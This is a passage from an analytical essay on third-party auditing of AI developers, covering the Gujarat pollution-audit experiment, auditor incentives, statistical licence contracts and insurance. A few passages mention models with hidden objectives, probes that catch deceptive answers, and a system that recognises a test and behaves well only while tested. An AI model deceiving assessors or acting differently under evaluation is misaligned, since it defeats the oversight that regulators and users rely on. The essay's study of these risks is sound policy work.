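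The claim that governments now demand proof of such absences is less convincing. Seth and Sankarapu compare 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents, but checked only four against the legal text. One of the four is California's SB 53, which they place in their worst category because outsiders lack the access to verify claims about catastrophic abilities. Yet SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a company can satisfy a law through its own statements, and say they assess only what outsiders could verify.

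Their remedy is to add evidence from inside the model. An outside verifier would reproduce three kinds:

- a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a property from the model's internal activity
- an experiment that alters parts of the model to see which ones its refusals depend on
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training

The verifier would publish the outcome even if the results failed to reproduce. In May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu thought that probes and smaller versions of the second experiment were feasible in secure hardware for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set was not yet practical for the largest models.

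The cited results are promising but insufficient. In one study, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, 100,000 answers would produce nearly 100 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so an auditor would still have to investigate each alarm. In another study, teams with interpretability tools were better at uncovering a model's hidden objective than a team without access to the data, but the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the tools and how much from the data.

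The pilot's example is also easier than the problem the pilot is meant to address. The developer would claim that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, a behaviour that a verifier can test with unseen prompts. Showing that a model has no hidden objective is much harder. Seth and Sankarapu concede that if the pilot fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

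That concession seems like the right rule for labels in general. A certificate should name the claim the assessor tested, and "not verifiable at present" should be a permitted result. Otherwise developers will meet an impossible requirement with whatever evidence the regulator will accept. A developer could also make a different claim, for example that its safeguards would contain the model even if it had a hidden objective. Auditors can test that claim by attacking the safeguards, although a model that behaves differently under test could complicate that work too.

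### Scarce assessors and large developers

Deeper audits and repeat audits draw on the same small pool of assessors. Repeating five out of 20 audits raises demand for assessors by a quarter, and an AAL-2 audit occupies a team for months. Brundage and colleagues warn that demanding more than the market can supply encourages corner-cutting, and suggest training academic researchers to do some of the work. They also note that auditors might turn down the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits, and propose narrow legal protection for auditors who follow good practice.

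Large developers can bear the cost of an audit much more easily than small ones. A $1 million audit would take 2% of annual revenue from a company that earns $50 million, but 0.02% from one that earns $5 billion. Anderson estimates that a startup selling specialised security hardware would need several million euros and several years to get Common Criteria certification, which protects established companies from competition. Reserving AAL-2 for the most advanced developers would spare many small ones this cost, though not a small company with a leading model.

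Established companies may also lobby for stricter rules that hurt their rivals. According to Anderson, smartcard makers pushed laboratories to require that competing products come from development systems cut off from the internet. This seriously inconvenienced ordinary technology firms, which rely on online tools, and Anderson argues that it was meant to. A regulator that receives a similar proposal for AI should ask whether it would make unsafe systems more likely to fail the assessment. If it wouldn't, the requirement makes evidence more expensive to produce without making it more rigorous.

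## Who chooses and pays the assessor

Even with labels and accreditation, a developer can still choose and pay its own assessor. In Gujarat, a state in western India, the pollution regulator let researchers run an experiment in which about half the factories in an audit scheme could no longer choose or pay their auditors. The experiment is probably the best evidence on what happens when clients can't choose who checks them.

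### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to file a yearly audit. The factory hired and paid an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney smoke, and send the results to the state's pollution board. The scheme had safeguards that would seem reasonable in an AI law. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

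Audit prices suggest that many auditors were not taking all the measurements they reported. A full set of measurements cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the scheme. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the board in 2009 and 2010. Of 473 factories, 233 joined the new system by random selection and 240 stayed in the old one. The new system worked like this:

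- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. The researchers raised this money themselves, so the experiment didn't test a levy on factories.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
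- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To check the audits done under the old system, the researchers also had the colleges back-check some of the factories that had stayed in it. About 56% of the back-check readings were within the legal limits, but the auditors had reported nearly 85% as compliant. The difference of 29 percentage points measures false reports of compliance. It shrank by 23 points, or about 80%, under the new system.

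The auditors' false readings also tended to fall just below the limit. For boiler dust, 73% of the readings they reported under the old system were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Under the new system the figures were 39% and 14%, so some auditors were probably still making numbers up.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories in the new one. So honest firms volunteering for the new system can't fully explain the improvement.

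About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories in the new system, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimated fall also depends heavily on a few extreme readings at old-system factories. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

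The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a factory's pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Factories seem to have cleaned up only where an honest report was likely to lead to penalties. Honest AI assessments would probably have little effect on developers either if regulators didn't act on bad results.

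### What nobody can credit to random assignment

The researchers introduced random assignment, flat pay and back-checks together because the sample was too small to test each separately. Their results therefore don't show how much of the 80% fall in false reports came from taking away the factories' choice of auditor. An AI law that only took away developers' choice of assessor might achieve much less.

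The parts probably depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or split it with the factory. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would stay valuable even with some back-checks. And an assigned auditor paid 24,000 rupees still couldn't afford to take the samples. The experiment doesn't test these theoretical arguments.

The accuracy bonus started a year after everything else, which gives some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at the new-system factories had been falling relative to the other factories, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. The money probably made auditors more truthful. But this is a before-and-after comparison, and something else could have changed at the start of that year.

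The team also ran a second experiment, in which retired board staff increased government inspections from about two a year to four. According to preliminary results in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), which covers both experiments, the extra inspections led to more citations but didn't significantly reduce pollution. The researchers suspect this was because an inspection was still several steps away from a penalty.

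The extra inspections led to an estimated fall of about 0.1 standard deviations, around half the effect of the audit reform. Both estimates are too imprecise to rule out that the two worked equally well, so they don't show that private audits work better than government inspections.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the audit reform's benefits at $7,300 per factory and its costs at $1,300. But it ran for only two years, and they warn that the people doing the back-checks might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

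### The case for letting assessors compete

Most proposals for private AI oversight would keep the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, in which the client chooses and pays the assessor. Supporters favor these proposals because nobody yet knows how to assess frontier AI well, and they expect competing assessors to find better methods faster than a government agency would.

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark set out the best-known version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments would decide what outcomes they want and license private regulators, and AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of them. Hadfield and Clark think that agencies lack the technical skill to write detailed rules, and that the industry bodies that now write technical standards don't answer to the public. A licensed regulator would answer to the government for its results and to its clients for its cost. (Clark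 is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be one of the clients.)

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier paper on the idea, specifies that private regulators would compete on things like price and convenience, not on how well they achieve public goals, while the government held quality steady.

I think the whole proposal depends on whether governments can do that.

In Gujarat, every auditor worked to the same legal limits and the board could withdraw certificates. Auditors still competed on leniency because the board couldn't tell which reports were false. The quality of an AI assessment is harder to measure than the dust covered by those audits.

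In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a scheme that would penalise developers for choosing a lax assessor. Developers could opt in to certification by a licensed private body, which would audit them once a year. Certified developers would be protected from tort lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models, unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the government found that a private body had been negligent, it could revoke the body's licence, and every developer the body had certified would lose this protection.

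A developer would then have a reason to avoid a certifier that was careless with its other clients. The strength of that reason depends on how often officials use their power to revoke. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer $2 million a year, and losing protection would cost it $100 million. The threat deters the developer only if it thinks the yearly chance of revocation is above 2%. Ball wants periodic reviews of each certifier, which would help, but also calls revocation "a blunt instrument" meant for serious misconduct. With so few frontier developers, one certifier might cover most of the industry, and officials could be reluctant to remove protection from all its clients at once.

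Fathom has qualified its support for competing IVOs. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, published in June 2026, it still favours them but says a competitive marketplace suits voluntary checks better than mandatory ones, and it wants checks for catastrophic risks to be mandatory. It also criticises OpenAI's plan to have developers retain their own auditors, and reports that Anthropic has called for pooled funding and safeguards against shopping.

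Critics focus on who hires the assessor. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that IVOs would have a financial reason to be lenient with the developers that select and pay them, and proposes mandatory insurance instead. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Chile's vehicle inspections support the critics. Pass rates jumped when a second firm arrived, and the researchers recommended one inspector per area.

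But competition doesn't require the client to choose the assessor. Gujarat's auditors competed for a bonus based on accuracy, and the factories had no say in who audited them. An AI regulator could similarly give more work to assessors whose findings prove accurate, and leave them free to invent their own methods. That would keep much of what Hadfield and Clark want from a market.

### Paying assessors for what they catch

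Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) find in *Both eyes open* that paying assessors a "bounty" for each unsafe developer they catch can defeat its own purpose. They recommend a "vigilant" incentive, which pays assessors every time except when the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected.

In their model, assessors first decide whether to invest in good detection. Companies see that decision, then decide whether to develop AI safely. Companies are racing each other, and cutting corners makes them faster.

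In a simplified version of the race, assessors have to catch more than half of the companies that cut corners to make safety the better choice. Two companies compete for a prize worth 100, and safety costs each of them 10. If both are safe, each has an even chance of winning and expects 50 − 10 = 40. If one cuts corners, it wins unless the assessor catches it, but it has a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves it with nothing. It expects 80 if nobody is checking, and 40, the same as if it had stayed safe, if the assessor catches half of all offenders.

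Now suppose a thorough assessor catches 60% of unsafe companies, a careless one catches none, and thorough work costs an extra 1 per company. The government pays 2 per company under either scheme, and it discovers every miss. An assessor's expected profit per company is:

| Assessor and companies | Bounty | Vigilant incentive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thorough, companies unsafe | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Thorough, companies safe | −1 | 1 |
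| Careless, companies unsafe | 0 | 0 |
| Careless, companies safe | 0 | 2 |

A thorough assessor makes companies behave safely, so it has no unsafe companies to catch. Under the bounty, it therefore loses 1. It would do better to be careless and earn 0, but then companies go back to cutting corners. Under the vigilant incentive, a thorough assessor earns 1 for deterring unsafe behavior, while a careless one earns nothing because the companies it should be watching are unsafe.

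The vigilant incentive therefore improves safety when detection is good enough to change what companies do and the payment covers the cost of thorough work. It doesn't help if companies would be safe anyway or would cut corners even with a thorough assessor. Bova and colleagues also find that generous payments can slow companies down where the risks are low.

The government also has to find out about the misses. If it discovered only 40% of them, a careless assessor in the example would earn 1.2, more than the 1 a thorough assessor would earn. The discovery rate has to be above 50% here, which would take a lot of back-checks or a higher payment.

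The model is more informative about assessors' effort than about their leniency, because its assessors don't hide what they find and it matches companies with assessors, so companies can't shop for an easy one. It also has 50 companies and 50 assessors, far more than frontier AI has. Within those limits, it supports Gujarat's choice to reward accuracy instead of the number of violations found.

### A clearinghouse for AI audits

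The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) comes closest to proposing the Gujarat system for AI. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, oversee them, and assign them to audits as a neutral intermediary. An opt-in fee on the industry would fund the system and help new audit firms get started. The proposal goes further than American financial auditing, where the PCAOB inspects auditors but companies still hire their own.

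METR has tested some models independently, so the proposal overstates the problem when it says that AI safety claims rely entirely on companies' own tests or on vendors the companies select. But the description is accurate for most assessments that need internal access.

The opt-in fee could be a weakness. Gujarat's factories had to use their assigned auditor. If a developer can stay out of the clearinghouse and earn the same legal benefit with an assessor it picked, the developers with the most to hide will stay out. To prevent this, the law would have to reserve the benefit, or a larger share of it, for developers that accept an assigned assessor.

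A central assigner must also be independent of politics. One reason the proposal gives for using private auditors is that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, but the clearinghouse would be federal too. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at a Commerce Department AI centre, which is supposed to be independent, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

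Evaluators are already politically controversial. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Assigning auditors by public lottery would make it hard to steer an audit to a friendly firm, but an administration could still keep firms it disliked off the list of accredited auditors. Accreditation decisions therefore need protection too, such as published reasons and a right of appeal.

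The government could also assess the models itself. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation as an obvious choice to decide whether a model is safe to release. Developers would no longer pay their own examiners, but the decision would be even more exposed to political pressure.

### Drawing lots at the frontier

Gujarat had hundreds of factories and dozens of audit firms. Suppose frontier AI has only five developers and six qualified assessors, two of them lenient. If developers choose, all five may go to the lenient two, capacity permitting. Random assignment gives each developer a one-in-three chance of a lenient assessor, which is a big improvement, but a lenient assessor still has no reason to change unless someone checks its work.

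The draw would often involve fewer than six names. Some assessors will own shares in a developer or have worked for it, others will be busy, and some will lack the right expertise or security. If only two remain, the developer can make a good guess at who will be chosen and start trying to win them over.

Developers will also have legitimate objections to some assessors. An assessor with access to a model's internals could leak secrets, and it might have worked for a rival the year before. But if developers could veto assessors freely, they could again shop for a lenient one. In the example, striking two strict assessors from the list would raise a developer's chance of drawing a lenient one from 33% to 50%. It would be safer to settle security requirements before the draw and have a neutral party rule on any later objection.

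Drawing a new assessor every year would waste scarce expertise. If an assessor needs two months to learn a company's systems and four months to audit them, it spends a third of its time learning. Over a three-year assignment with yearly audits, that share falls to a seventh. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex audits for this reason. But a developer that draws a lenient assessor would keep it for three years, and the two would have longer to become friendly.

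Back-checks at Gujarat's rate would be too rare for an AI assessor that does one audit a year. The assessor would have a 20% chance of being back-checked that year, whereas a Gujarat auditor who made 15 visits a year had about a 96% chance that at least one would be. Repeating part of every audit, chosen at random afterwards, would check every assessor's work each year without doubling it. The developer would have to preserve the version of the model that the assessor tested, since a later version might behave differently.

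Someone also has to repeat the assessments. Gujarat used engineering colleges that never competed for the audits they were checking. If six AI assessors checked each other, they might go easy on colleagues who would soon check them, or be harsh to hurt a competitor. Government institutes that test models but don't sell audits, such as the UK AI Security Institute, would be better suited to this.

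The accuracy bonus is harder to copy. Gujarat could rank its auditors because each one produced many readings, but a ranking of six assessors based on one or two audits each would mostly reflect luck. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative in which the person in charge secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could give assessors a model with a planted fault and pay a bonus to those that find it. This would test competence better than honesty, because an assessor that suspects a trap will report whatever it finds. It would work best if the planted faults looked like ordinary ones.

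The audits would be easy to fund. Five audits at $1 million each, plus repeat work equivalent to one more, would cost $6 million, or $1.2 million per developer. That is about 0.01% of what a company spending $10 billion on AI development would spend. But a flat fee would encourage assessors to skimp on audits of the most complicated developers, so the clearinghouse would have to set the fee and the minimum scope of each audit together.

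With only five developers, nobody could run a convincing experiment on whether any of this works. Hiring software would be a better place to test it, because there are many more vendors and employers, and an auditor's bias calculations are fairly easy to repeat. A state could assign auditors at random to half of the companies, let the other half choose their own, and back-check both groups. If it also varied the auditors' pay and the rate of back-checks, it could measure the effect of each, which the Gujarat experiment was too small to show.

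## Tying the legal benefit to test results

Assigned assessors and back-checks would make test results more trustworthy, but lawmakers would still have to decide how much a developer may earn after each result. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, propose setting these amounts through what they call a statistical contract. The regulator publishes a menu of licences, each with its own cap on earnings for every possible test result. The developer picks a licence, pays a non-refundable cost *C* for the test, and may then earn up to the cap for its result. The regulator chooses the menu so that a developer that knows its product is bad can't expect to earn back more than *C*, and so has no reason to apply.

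Bates and colleagues illustrate the problem with drugs. Suppose a clinical trial costs $10 million and leads to approval for 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If an approved drug earns $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to lose $5 million, so it doesn't apply. If an approved drug earns $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million, so it does. If companies then test 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs will be ineffective, even though the trial is just as rigorous. To ensure that a company can't expect to profit from testing a bad product, the product's chance of passing must be no more than the cost of the test divided by the reward for passing.

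Simplified versions of the American drug rules don't always meet that condition. Bates and colleagues assume that the trials cost $50 million in total. If approval requires two successful trials, a company loses money on average by testing a placebo, unless the placebo would earn something like $100 billion once approved. Under a much looser rule that requires only one success in two trials, testing a placebo that would earn $10 billion if approved has an expected profit of $444 million. The calculation leaves out lawsuits, damage to reputation and penalties for knowingly testing a useless drug, so real companies have more reason to be honest than it suggests.

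### How much a pass can safely be worth

Suppose an AI law treats a system as non-compliant if it gives a harmful answer to at least 5% of prompts of a certain kind. A good system does so 1% of the time. The table shows three possible tests, each with the same fee *C* for simplicity.

| Test | Non-compliant system passes | Good system passes | Largest safe licence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 trials, no failures allowed | 59.9% | 90.4% | 1.67*C* |
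| 100 trials, at most one failure | 3.7% | 73.6% | 27*C* |
| 200 trials, at most three failures | 0.9% | 85.8% | 110*C* |

The largest safe licence is *C* divided by the pass rate of a system that fails exactly 5% of the time. Worse systems pass less often, so the same limit deters their developers too. A regulator can therefore safely attach a larger legal benefit to stronger evidence.

Suppose the fee is $1 million and the law gives a $20 million benefit for passing either of the first two tests. A non-compliant developer expects to lose about $260,000 on the 100-trial test but to gain $11 million on the 10-trial test. Good developers also prefer the weaker test, as in the earlier model.

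If the licence is instead worth $1.6 million for passing the short test and $26 million for passing the long one, a non-compliant developer loses money on average whichever test it takes. A compliant developer expects about $0.4 million from the short test and $18.1 million from the long one, so it chooses the long one. Unlike the bonus for a rigorous pass in the worked model, these licences also give non-compliant developers a reason not to take either test.

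A regulator that lets developers choose the size of the test has to set a minimum size or lower the benefit for small tests. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) finds that a company with a product below the required standard always picks the smallest test allowed, because more data would make the product's shortfall more likely to show. The paper also counts it as a harm of strict rules when companies with good products never apply. In the example, a good developer won't pay for the 100-trial test if its market is worth less than about 1.4*C*, which could shut out useful systems for small groups of customers.

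The regulator doesn't need to know how large each developer's market is. Bates and colleagues suggest that it let developers propose their own licences and check only that a non-compliant developer couldn't expect to profit. A developer with a market worth 27*C* would propose something like the 100-trial test, because it gains nothing from a licence larger than its market.

### Releasing the benefit in stages

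A regulator can also let the benefit grow as results come in. In the example, a developer's score could start at 1, rise by about 4.2% after each clean trial, and be divided by five after each failure. On average, the score would stay the same if the system fails 5% of the time and grow if it fails less often.

Statisticians call such a score an e-value. It is never negative and averages at most 1 for any non-compliant system, so a licence worth *C* times the score can't be profitable on average for such a system. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) uses the same idea to describe a licence that becomes more valuable as the evidence gets stronger.

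Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, show how to pay out part of the reward early. They rely on a result called Ville's inequality, which implies that a non-compliant system's score has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, at most a 1-in-100 chance of ever reaching 100, and so on. A $5 million reward for reaching 20 therefore costs the regulator at most $250,000 on average for each non-compliant applicant. If these costs add up to no more than the fee, non-compliant developers can't profit. With a fee of $1 million, one possible schedule is:

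| Score reached | Clean trials needed, if there are no failures | Extra benefit | Expected cost for a non-compliant applicant, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 40 | $1.25 million | $250,000 |
| 20 | 73 | $5 million | $250,000 |
| 100 | 112 | $50 million | $500,000 |

One failure sets a developer back by about 39 clean trials. The guarantee holds no matter when testing stops, so the developer can't gain by waiting for a lucky streak. An ordinary test loses its guarantee if the developer can stop whenever the results look good.

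### Two bad models and a good record

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) applies licences to the case where an AI regulator can see a system's outputs but not its internals. It sets two conditions for the menu of licences. Under "obedience", a non-compliant developer can't expect to earn more than its entry fee from any licence. Under "feasibility", every compliant developer can expect to earn more than the fee from at least one licence. If both hold, compliant developers enter the market and the others stay out.

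Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu exists exactly when the set of non-compliant evidence distributions is closed and convex. An evidence distribution lists how often a system produces each possible result. The set is convex if every random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant. It is closed if it includes its boundary, so a ban on failure rates of "at least 5%" qualifies but a ban on rates "above 5%" doesn't. Under the second ban, a licence would have to reward a system at exactly 5% but not one slightly above it, which is impossible because the licence's expected value changes continuously with the failure rate.

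A single limit on the failure rate meets the condition, because mixing two systems that each fail at least 5% of the time can't bring the rate below 5%. A checklist may not. Suppose a law requires a failure rate below 5% on hacking prompts and below 5% on bioweapons prompts:

| System | Hacking failures | Bioweapons failures | Meets both limits? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 8% | 0% | No |
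| Model B | 0% | 8% | No |
| Each prompt goes to A or B at random | 4% | 4% | Yes |

The developer has met both limits without improving either model. Making the licence's value depend on individual results can't fix this. If the licence is worth 0.9*C* on average to a developer that uses only A, and the same to one that uses only B, it is also worth 0.9*C* on average to one that uses both, because half of the results come from each model. The regulator can make the mixture profitable only by making A or B profitable too.

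The regulator could instead treat every such mixture as non-compliant. In this example, the two failure rates would then have to add up to less than 5%. Systems that fail 3% of the time in each area would lose their licences, even though they are within both original limits. With ten areas, the average failure rate would have to be below 0.5%. The regulator could also issue a separate licence for each area, but that works only if the developer can sell those uses separately.

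Singh and colleagues describe mixing as a way to evade the rules, which seems only partly right. A single model that fails 4% of the time in each area would produce the same test results as the mixture and expose users to the same risk. If a 4% failure rate is too dangerous, the limits are too loose. More troubling, the theorem implies that a regulator can't reward the single 4% model without also rewarding A or B.

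The problem shrinks when the regulator judges many results together. Suppose it runs 2,000 prompts in each area and allows at most 89 failures in each. A system that fails at least 5% of the time in either area then has at most about a 14% chance of passing, while the 4% mixture has about a 74% chance. A licence worth up to 7*C* would reward the mixture and deter developers that use A or B alone. This is consistent with the theorem, because a batch of results from a system that switches between models on every prompt isn't an average of a batch from A and a batch from B. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (Ramdas, 2026) also finds, in a related problem, that two independent observations can support a contract that one can't. Checklists are therefore harder to enforce through licences, but a regulator with enough independent evidence can still use them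 for systems comfortably within every limit.

### Three experiments with licences

In the first experiment by Singh and colleagues, the regulator prohibits three simulated systems. Each system produces two of three results 35% of the time each and the other 30% of the time, and the less frequent result is different for each system. A developer picks one of the systems at random for every task, so each result appears a third of the time. A regulator that compares the record only with the three prohibited systems grants a licence, while one that also prohibits their mixtures doesn't. This demonstrates the loophole, but only because Singh and colleagues assume that the mixture should be prohibited.

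The second experiment uses photos of birds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear against water, so a model can score well by using the background instead of the bird. The regulator wants to exclude models that do this. With a fee of 15 and a maximum licence of 250, a model trained to avoid the shortcut reached the maximum, while an ordinary model didn't earn back its fee. Most of the difference came from unusual photos, such as waterbirds on land. However, the regulator built its definition of non-compliance from the ordinary model itself, mixed with random guesses. An AI regulator would rarely have such a precise description of the system it wanted to exclude.

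In the third experiment, on fairness, simulated developers could get a licence if the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions was below 0.6. Non-compliant developers had no reason to enter, but some compliant developers with a gap of 0.5 might also stay out, because the licence used a simple measure that overstates the gap. When one group gets a favourable decision 10% of the time and the other 60%, the true gap is 0.5, but the measure averages 0.58. Developers with gaps of 0.45 took part. A regulator can therefore run the scheme with an imperfect measure, though it would lose some compliant developers near the limit.

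None of the experiments involved real companies deciding whether to apply, so they test the calculations but don't show whether developers would respond as the theory predicts.

### When the safe limit falls

The safe limit depends on a non-compliant system's real chance of passing, which may be much higher than the test's design suggests. The table shows how several problems would affect the 100-trial test.

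| Problem | Non-compliant system passes | Largest safe licence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.7% | 27*C* |
| The developer runs the test 20 times in private and files the best result | 53% | 1.9*C* |
| The 100 prompts are really ten prompts, each with ten near-copies | 59.9% | 1.67*C* |
| The assessor passes half of the non-compliant systems that fail | 52% | 1.9*C* |
| The system recognises the test and behaves like a good one | 73.6% | 1.36*C* |

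In the first of these cases, the private runs have to be cheap. If the developer paid the full fee for every attempt, it would lose money on average each time, so repeating the test wouldn't help. Ramdas assumes that the experiment is verifiable and says that data manipulation is "arguably impossible to handle" within this kind of theory. An outside assessor therefore needs to draw the prompts and record every run.

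The leniency case is the most relevant to equal acceptance. If any licensed assessor can award the 27*C* licence, the most lenient assessor determines how much the licence can safely be worth. A larger benefit also gives developers more reason to seek out that assessor, much as finer capital charges raised insurers' demand for lenient ratings. Regulators would therefore need to have back-checks in place before offering generous licences.

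A more basic problem is that the contract deters only developers that know or strongly suspect that their systems are bad. Suppose the licence is worth 20*C*, and a developer thinks there is a 98% chance that its system fails 5% of the time and a 2% chance that it fails 1% of the time. The developer still expects a small profit from taking the 100-trial test. If every applicant is in this position and has judged its chances correctly, 71% of the systems that pass will be non-compliant.

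*Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) gives a formula for the worst case. In the example, a regulator that wants no more than 10% of approved systems to be non-compliant has to limit the licence to about 3.9*C*, a seventh of the original limit. A developer then applies only if it thinks its system has at least a 31% chance of being good. Risk-averse developers would need to be more confident, which keeps out more doubtful systems but may also discourage good ones. Since AI developers are often unsure how their own models will behave, the lower limit seems the safer starting point.

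**Rare harms** seldom show up in such tests. If a system counts as non-compliant when it causes a disaster once in a million prompts, 1,000 clean trials support a licence worth only 1.001*C*. A licence worth 27*C* would require about 3.3 million. For catastrophic risks, a regulator would need a test that makes the dangerous behaviour more likely to appear, such as a determined attack on the safeguards, and would then have to estimate how often a non-compliant system passes it.

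**The system may change after the test.** *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of companies' terms for offering language models, found no contract that guarantees a stable model or promises to announce changes. Four of the six companies it covers also offer general model names that they redirect to newer models. A licence based on one version's test results could easily end up protecting a different version.

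Continued testing would help, but the payment rule needs care. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) considers a customer who pays for a good model but whose provider might secretly substitute a cheaper one. If the customer pays for each success and leaves after the first, the provider receives one payment whichever model it uses. In the paper's data, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, but Opus cost 3.4 times as much to run, so the provider would earn more by using Sonnet. If the customer pays only for a perfect record and leaves after the first failure, the provider never gets paid and again has no reason to use the better model. The paper recommends basing payment on how much more closely the whole record so far fits the better model than the cheaper one. A regulator could use a similar running record to decide whether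 to keep a licence in force.

### Wider use, longer approval or stronger protection

A law could allow wider use of an AI system as the evidence improves, rather than cap the developer's profits directly. An AI medical assistant might start in one hospital, then move to ten, and become available nationally after it reaches the highest score. Chugg and colleagues' staged contract fits this approach well because it assumes that the developer keeps what it has already earned. Publishing a model's weights should be the last stage, since nobody can recall them if later tests go badly.

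Regulators could also vary the length of the approval with the strength of the test. If a system earns $100 million in profit a year and its test costs $1 million, the 10-trial test justifies about six days of approval, the 100-trial test about 98 days, and the 200-trial test about 13 months. These figures assume that developers know their own quality and nobody cheats. When the market is large and the test is cheap, a weak test can justify only a short approval.

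European medicine regulation uses approval periods similarly. A full approval lasts five years and can then become unlimited, according to EUPATI's *Non-standard marketing authorisations*, a guide for patients. A conditional approval, for medicines that address an unmet medical need, is based on less complete data. It lasts one year and can be renewed, and the company has to meet obligations that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) reviews every year. EMA's *Conditional marketing authorisation* reports that comprehensive data took about four years on average. A company might therefore renew several times before the evidence is complete, and a year of sales can bring in far more than the trial behind the approval cost. The shorter term gives regulators regular chances to reconsider, but nobody has made it short enough to deter a company that knows its medicine doesn't work.

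Liability protection can also have levels. The American SAFETY Act of 2002 limits lawsuits against sellers of anti-terrorism technology after an attack. The Department of Homeland Security, or DHS, decides how much protection each product gets, and a one-page summary from DHS matches the protection to the evidence:

| Evidence that the technology works | Protection |
| --- | --- |
| Has potential but needs more proof | Liability cap for specified tests, for up to three years |
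| Proven, with confidence that the results are repeatable | Liability cap for products deployed during the approval period |
| Consistently proven, with high confidence that it will stay effective | The cap, plus the government contractor defence |

The government contractor defence can free a company from all liability if its product met specifications that the government had approved. DHS's *Developmental Testing & Evaluation (DT&E) Designations* explains that the lowest level of protection covers a trial period in which the company collects the data it needs for the next level. A new company can therefore get some protection without its early evidence being treated as equal to a long record. No court had tested the SAFETY Act's protections by the end of 2015, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies*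 (2015), so the act shows that a government can tie levels of protection to evidence, but shows little about whether companies produced better evidence as a result.

For AI, liability protection is probably the riskiest of the three benefits to scale up. Shi and colleagues assume that approval is worth at least as much to a developer with a good product as to one with a bad product. That is plausible for market access, because good products tend to sell better and last longer. But a liability shield can be worth more to a developer with a bad product, because it saves the most money for whoever is most likely to cause harm. If a shield would save a good developer $10 million and a non-compliant one $50 million, and the 100-trial test costs $1 million, the non-compliant developer expects to gain about $850,000 by applying. To remove that incentive, the regulator would have to cap what the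 shield could save the worst applicant at about $27 million, however little a good developer would have needed.

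## Insurance premiums as a price on weak evidence

To set a safe cap on a licence, a regulator has to estimate how often bad systems pass each test. A liability insurer has its own reason to make that estimate, because it pays for harm its clients cause and loses money if it charges a risky client too little. It should therefore charge a developer less when rigorous evidence shows that a system is safe, even if no regulator has ranked the assessors.

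### What a better test is worth to an insurer

Take the two tests from the worked model, where 70% of systems are safe. Suppose an unsafe system has a 10% chance each year of causing a $100 million claim, and a safe one has a 1% chance. If the insurer charges only the claims it expects to pay, with nothing added for costs or profit, the premiums are:

| Evidence | Chance that the system is unsafe | Yearly premium |
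| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | $3.70 million |
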